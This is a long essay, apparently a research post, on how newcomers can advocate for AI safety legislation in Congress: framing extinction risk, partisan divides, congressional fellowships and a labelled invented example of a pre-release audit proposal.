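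ControlAI objects to recasting the risk in terms of what lawmakers already care about because a small victory may not reduce the risk of extinction at all. Miotti thinks that slowing the race to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat. The group therefore won't support data centre moratoriums, even though doing so would bring it allies with far more votes. The objection seems right about moratoriums, since companies can build elsewhere, but too harsh about testing and incident reports. A government would need to know what the leading models can do to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

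The more common danger is that an office accepts the translated argument but draws the opposite conclusion. In *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), the pseudonymous writer zroe1 used one language model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

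*What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 such members, ten of them Republicans. In the writer's judgement, six of the ten were concerned only or mostly with winning a race against China, compared with one of the other 11. The six include Brett Guthrie, whose committee handles much of the House's AI legislation and who has asked "who will win the war for AI?" If a newcomer persuades Guthrie that AGI is near and important for national security, he may well decide that American companies should build it faster.

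The writer admits that the scores are noisy, and a search of public statements misses what members say in private. But the list is useful because it separates belief in powerful AI from fear of it, and shows that someone can hold both views. Moran wants the United States to stay ahead of China and has called for investment in understanding and controlling AI systems. An advocate who begins with China should therefore request something that would make AI safer, such as better protection against model theft, rather than leave the member to work out what follows.

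Starting with what lawmakers already care about can also make a newcomer look dishonest. Suppose someone from an AI safety group spends three meetings discussing a deepfake bill with a staffer, who then reads on the group's website that it exists to prevent human extinction. The staffer may wonder what the bill was really for. The newcomer could have avoided this by saying in the first meeting, "Our main worry is losing control of advanced AI, and this bill deals with a smaller problem that we also care about."

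### Party labels

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on AI since 2023, so word choice can now make a newcomer sound partisan. In June 2026, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The reporter acknowledged that the sorting was subjective, and members who are positive about AI may still want safety tests.

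When NOTUS asked offices to check their labels, Democratic communications staff sent anxious messages saying that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen members moved out of that category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "positive". So Democratic offices may be warier of anything that sounds hostile to AI than a newcomer expects, even though many of their voters dislike AI.

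The size of the request hardly matters to some Republicans. Representative Tom McClintock told NOTUS, "The less government is involved in this, the better," so he would presumably vote against a modest rule just as he would against a ban.

Some Republicans already describe the danger in their own terms. Senator Josh Hawley has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", and Miotti quotes Vice President Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Most of the lawmakers who were most worried about extinction in zroe1's analysis were Democrats, but these remarks suggest that a newcomer can describe the full risk to a conservative without using progressive language. Calling the risk an effective altruist concern would be a mistake in any office that follows the administration's attacks on that movement.

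### How the setting has changed

The change began before 2026. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi opened with a clip from *The Matrix*. He later said that AI, whether American or Chinese, should not be released "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, Abby Babby (2025) told people who brief policymakers to watch the whole hearing.

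In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and other experts. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously. His answer suggests that people who reject the extinction argument may still support an advocate's request.

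Members at the same roundtable still asked about familiar concerns, such as pornographic deepfakes and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and one asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A newcomer there could have started with any of these subjects and reached the larger risk within minutes.

AI companies have changed their message more than once. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* recounts that by his May 2025 hearing, he was saying that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". On 9 September 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to pass AI safety legislation, and LaCasse reports that it wanted mandatory national requirements. Newcomers can now say that even the industry's largest companies want rules. But an advocate who relies on the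 executives' authority, as García Martínez does to begin a briefing, may have to explain why if the executives change position again.

The industry's alarm doesn't persuade everyone, either. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and found it suspicious that business leaders would seek rules that could bankrupt them. Speaker Johnson instead said that Congress was "less qualified" than the developers to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

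Members of both parties asked for action anyway. In mid-September, seven Democrats and three Republicans urged House leaders to take up AI safety legislation immediately, writing that Congress "may not receive another warning shot" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). The next week, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) released a letter asking Trump to coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting.

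On 19 November, Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 other founding members are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the seven represent Utah, where the White House had helped stop a state AI safety bill in February.

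The caucus is candid about the risk but makes limited requests. Rep. George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), mentions "loss of control over advanced systems" in its second paragraph and then promises "targeted" measures. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. Casar and Ansari joined even though they want to ban superintelligence, so supporters of the two approaches can share a coalition for now.

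Joining a caucus, like signing a statement, commits a lawmaker to little, and a caucus can't send a bill to the floor. But this one plans to brief members and staff after AI incidents and to help members outside the committees of jurisdiction contribute to legislation. It will need outside experts for both, which gives technically trained newcomers a way to get involved.

### Does the advice from 2023 still hold?

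In 2023, a newcomer who mentioned extinction risked being the first person to bring it up in that office, which was a reasonable argument for starting with something else. That argument is much weaker now that a Republican has raised human destruction at a House roundtable and a bipartisan caucus has mentioned loss of control in its founding announcement. Avoiding the subject now gains a newcomer little and can look evasive.

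The advice to ask for a specific, limited step holds up better today, because a bill still faces the same obstacles in Congress and now also a president who calls the fear a hoax. The advice to keep the issue bipartisan matters more than it did in 2023, when the parties agreed more easily.

The mood could also change back. The Senate went from discussing how to restrain AI in 2023 to discussing how to build more of it in May 2025, and much of the present alarm comes from a few incidents in the summer of 2026. Newcomers who rely on that alarm instead of making the case themselves may have to explain again in a year or two why anyone should be worried.

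## How can a newcomer acquire political judgement?

Whether to open a meeting with extinction or with deepfakes depends partly on who is in the room, and newcomers have to guess how each office will react. They can prepare for some of this by reading the rules, calendars and committee rosters that Congress publishes. The fellowship programme TechCongress covers much of the rest in three weeks. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, new fellows study floor procedure, committee jurisdictions, memo writing and oversight letters before they start work.

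Practitioners say people learn timing, whom to trust and when a refusal is final mostly by doing the work. A newcomer can't learn from a roster whether an aide who says "maybe next year" means it. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2026) compares acquiring this judgement to learning tennis, where she still missed half her serves after reading Andre Agassi's memoir and queuing for Wimbledon.

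David Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) has the best evidence on how long the learning takes. He interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. One fellow said that 95% of the learning was "just showing up", and that at first he had probably made extra work for colleagues, who had to fix what he wrote. Yet fellows could take on serious responsibilities within two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Other comments described fellows becoming fully effective after about a year, which is when most of these fellowships end.

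A newcomer can work out some of the supposedly unwritten knowledge from procedure. A junior aide's refusal often reflects that month's priorities, so it may be worth asking again with a new cosponsor. If a committee chair refuses to put a provision in this year's defence bill, the matter is usually closed until next year. Telling whether the chair is bargaining is much harder, and probably requires having watched the same chair say no before.

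### How Booth, Wagstaff and García Martínez learned

Booth told Brown CS (2024) that moving into AI policy was "a slow burn". Small policy questions began to bother her at Google, where parents filed bug reports about the results of a search for dinosaurs. She then spent about two years with the Senate Banking Committee. Her talks since then suggest that a technical person should start by finding out which laws already apply. She argues, according to Bay Area Science's *Musings on AI Policy from a Former U.S. Senate Staffer*, that consumer protection laws are an essential first defence for AI safety. Checking existing law first is a good habit, but there is far more law on banking than on the control of advanced AI.

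Wagstaff learned by taking a bill from idea to introduction, as she describes in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Expert in the U.S. Congress*. She listed possible AI bills, and Senator Kelly told her which ones mattered most to him. She says a talented team then worked for months just to get the AI literacy bill introduced. Kelly set the priorities before most of the work began, whereas a newcomer might expect to choose the policy and then persuade the senator.

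She advises technical people to set up alerts for AI bills on Congress's website and to answer agencies' requests for public comment. The White House received only 350 comments on its plan for AI research, far fewer than on its AI Action Plan. A careful comment there was therefore more likely to be read properly, although fewer officials may have cared about the result.

García Martínez usually briefed politicians with a colleague, who could tell her afterwards what she had missed. She recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and using the rest to test new examples. When someone criticises the pitch, she asks how many others have said the same. She'll change a minor point after a few complaints, but she wants much more evidence before changing a message she cares about.

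She also wants newcomers to decide early what they can give up. Someone who wants a price on carbon may prefer a tax, but if tradable permits would also work, they can offer those to win support. She calls this not losing the building permit "over a windowsill". Newcomers can do this part in advance, and technical people may be good at it because it requires knowing which parts of a design the rest depends on.

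Technical skill may matter less than newcomers hope. One of the fellows with the most policy experience told Shorr, "I'm an activist more than a technologist", and credited their success to breaking problems into small pieces. Another worried about sounding too confident on technical subjects outside their own field. An aide who hears "AI expert" may not know that a robotics specialist could know little about chip exports.

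### Fellowships and junior jobs

The main routes differ a good deal in pay and length.

| Route | Recent size | Length | Pay | Where people work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early career | 15 fellows in 2026, both tracks together | 10 months | $6,500 a month | Congress |
| TechCongress, senior | Included above | 12 months | $96,750 a year | Congress |
| AAAS congressional fellowships | 36 fellows | Usually a year | Stipend from AAAS or a partner society | Congress |
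| Horizon | 35 fellows in 2026 | Up to two years | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows | Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| Legislative correspondent in the House | Depends on vacancies | Open-ended | Median of $66,866 a year | One member's office |

TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* asks for two to six years of experience, while TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* asks for at least eight. Neither requires a background in government. The benefits include $500 for professional clothes. The count of 15 comes from TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The programme places fellows with both parties.

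Horizon trains its fellows part-time and remotely for about three months, so they can keep their jobs while they learn how the federal government works. The stipends in the table come from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. A full Horizon fellow in a House office earns about 44% more than the median legislative assistant, and nearly as much as a legislative director. A newcomer should probably avoid mentioning this to lower-paid colleagues.

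TechCongress says no fellow has ever failed to find a host, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service claims a 100% placement rate in its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. These records are weak evidence that offices value the fellows highly, because the offices get them free. Wagstaff counted about 90 openings for the 36 AAAS fellows.

It means more when an office later pays a fellow from its own budget. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by the end of 2025. Some of them would probably have found a job in Congress anyway.

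Junior staff learn less about AI but see more of the office's work. *The US AI policy landscape* advises people early in their careers to value contacts and general policy skills over a job title with AI in it. It makes an exception for those who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years. Many AI safety newcomers expect this, so the exception may be more relevant to them than the general advice.

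### Do fellows change what offices do?

Nobody seems to have measured well how newcomers acquire political judgement. Shorr wrote that his evaluation, which TechCongress helped design, did not focus on judging performance. It is more useful as a description of the work. Seven of the ten fellows had used letters to agencies or companies to get things done, and six had staffed hearings, but only two had worked on bills. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get legislation passed.

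Fellows seem most useful when lobbyists visit. Shorr's interviewees valued having someone in the room who could tell whether a technical claim made sense. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson describes asking lobbyists questions that showed their company wasn't really trying to solve the problem. She worked for Senator Ben Ray Luján, whose staff spent two to five days preparing him for each hearing. Her technical knowledge could therefore also shape the few questions he had time to ask.

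Larger claims about fellows' influence need more caution. TechCongress' *Our impact* credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from China's Xinjiang region. Both chambers passed the law almost without opposition, so it probably did not depend on a fellow.

Researchers could use the shortage of AAAS fellows to test how fellows affect their host offices. If there are 36 fellows for about 90 openings, some 54 stay empty. They could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one. The comparison would be imperfect because the fellows choose their hosts, but it would be better evidence than the programmes' lists of achievements.

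Even an excellent fellow usually leaves, and the office has to start again. Kevin Kosar asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress did so from 1972 until the 1990s through its Office of Technology Assessment. Committee leaders requested its studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Members could therefore cite a report without the other side dismissing it as a lobbyist's work.

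Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. For about $60 million, before benefits, Congress could instead pay Horizon's full stipend to one technologist for each of its 535 members. These technologists would do a different job from the office. Germany still has a similar office, and it published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. That is quick for a study but too slow for an aide preparing for a hearing that week.

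Kosar thinks the obstacle to a new office is political will, because voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff. Such an office could confirm that a technical claim is correct, but newcomers would still have to work out who should hear it and when.

### An invented example: audits before release

The researcher, the congresswoman and the proposal in this example are all invented. In January 2027, a researcher wants independent auditors to examine every frontier model before its release. Her first draft reads:

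> Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years. Congress should create an agency to license independent auditors. No company should release a frontier model until an auditor has certified that it is safe.

An aide could agree with all of this and still have nothing to act on. The draft doesn't define "frontier model" or "safe". A new agency with power over private companies would involve several committees, and most developers would have a reason to fight it. The aide may also ask why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can't do the job, and the researcher will need to explain that its tests are voluntary. She will also need a view on the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which has to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

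After talking to a former committee aide, she rewrites the plan.

| Question | Revised answer |
|---|---|
| Committee | House Armed Services, because the plan now covers only models the Defense Department uses |
| Champion | A congresswoman on that committee, from the new majority, who has asked about AI failures at hearings |
| Must-pass bill | The fiscal 2028 NDAA |
| Likely opponents | Officials who want new models quickly, and developers who fear that civilian audits will follow |
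| Affected constituents | Personnel at an air base in her district, and a local firm that tests software |
| Implementing agency | The Defense Department team that assesses AI models |
| Smallest acceptable version | A one-year pilot on two models, though she will ask for three |
| Ask for the first meeting | Will she submit the text to the committee before its deadline for requests? |

The researcher leaves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation out of the text on purpose. Giving it a duty could let the House Science and Senate Commerce committees claim jurisdiction over part of the provision, and either might block it. The researcher includes the air base because the aide will ask who in the district cares. Rajwal, who visited four Georgia offices with other students after a policy workshop, calls the same lesson "think locally first".

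The new draft is also short enough for the aide to forward:

> Before the Defense Department uses a new frontier model, an auditor with no financial ties to its developer shall test the model for dangerous failures. The department shall run a one-year pilot on three models and report the results to the Armed Services committees.

She then decides what she won't give up. The auditor must be independent, test the model itself and finish before anyone relies on it. She would accept two models instead of three, or let the department choose who pays. She plans to refuse an audit that checks only the developer's paperwork. If the aide says the deadline has passed, she will ask for a paragraph of report language and the name of the committee aide who handles AI.

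### How much adapting is too much?

The second draft has a much better chance than the first, but it no longer achieves the researcher's goal, because a company could still release a model to the public without any audit as long as the military wasn't using it.

Each change was sensible, so this kind of loss is easy to miss. If a proposal goes through five concessions and each keeps 80% of the remaining value, only about 33% is left. Here, most of the loss came from changing "every release" to "military use". She can reasonably reply that a pilot would train auditors and produce methods for a later law. Illinois added audits after California had passed a weaker law, so a stronger law could follow here too, but only if someone comes back to ask for what was dropped.

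García Martínez warns that advocates who overcorrect in response to early feedback can dilute a proposal "until its essence disappears entirely". A reader who had worked in policy replied that getting such an uncertain subject onto the agenda can be a success, even if the champion understates its scale or urgency. That may be right for a first meeting, but in later meetings it can become an excuse for continuing to understate the problem.

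Fellows are under more pressure to adapt than outside advocates, because they serve the office's agenda and may want a job there afterwards. One fellow told Shorr that success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for". A fellow who judges ideas that way for a year may stop suggesting anything the boss would dislike. But a senior staffer told Shorr that the most successful fellows push their offices somewhat, so the office may not want a fellow who always agrees.

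A newcomer can guard against this by writing down what the policy has to achieve. She can do this before the first meeting, then ask a friend outside government to check each new draft against the note. The researcher would have written "before public release", and her friend would have seen that the second draft didn't meet that requirement. She might still submit it, but she would know that she hadn't yet asked Congress for what she wanted.
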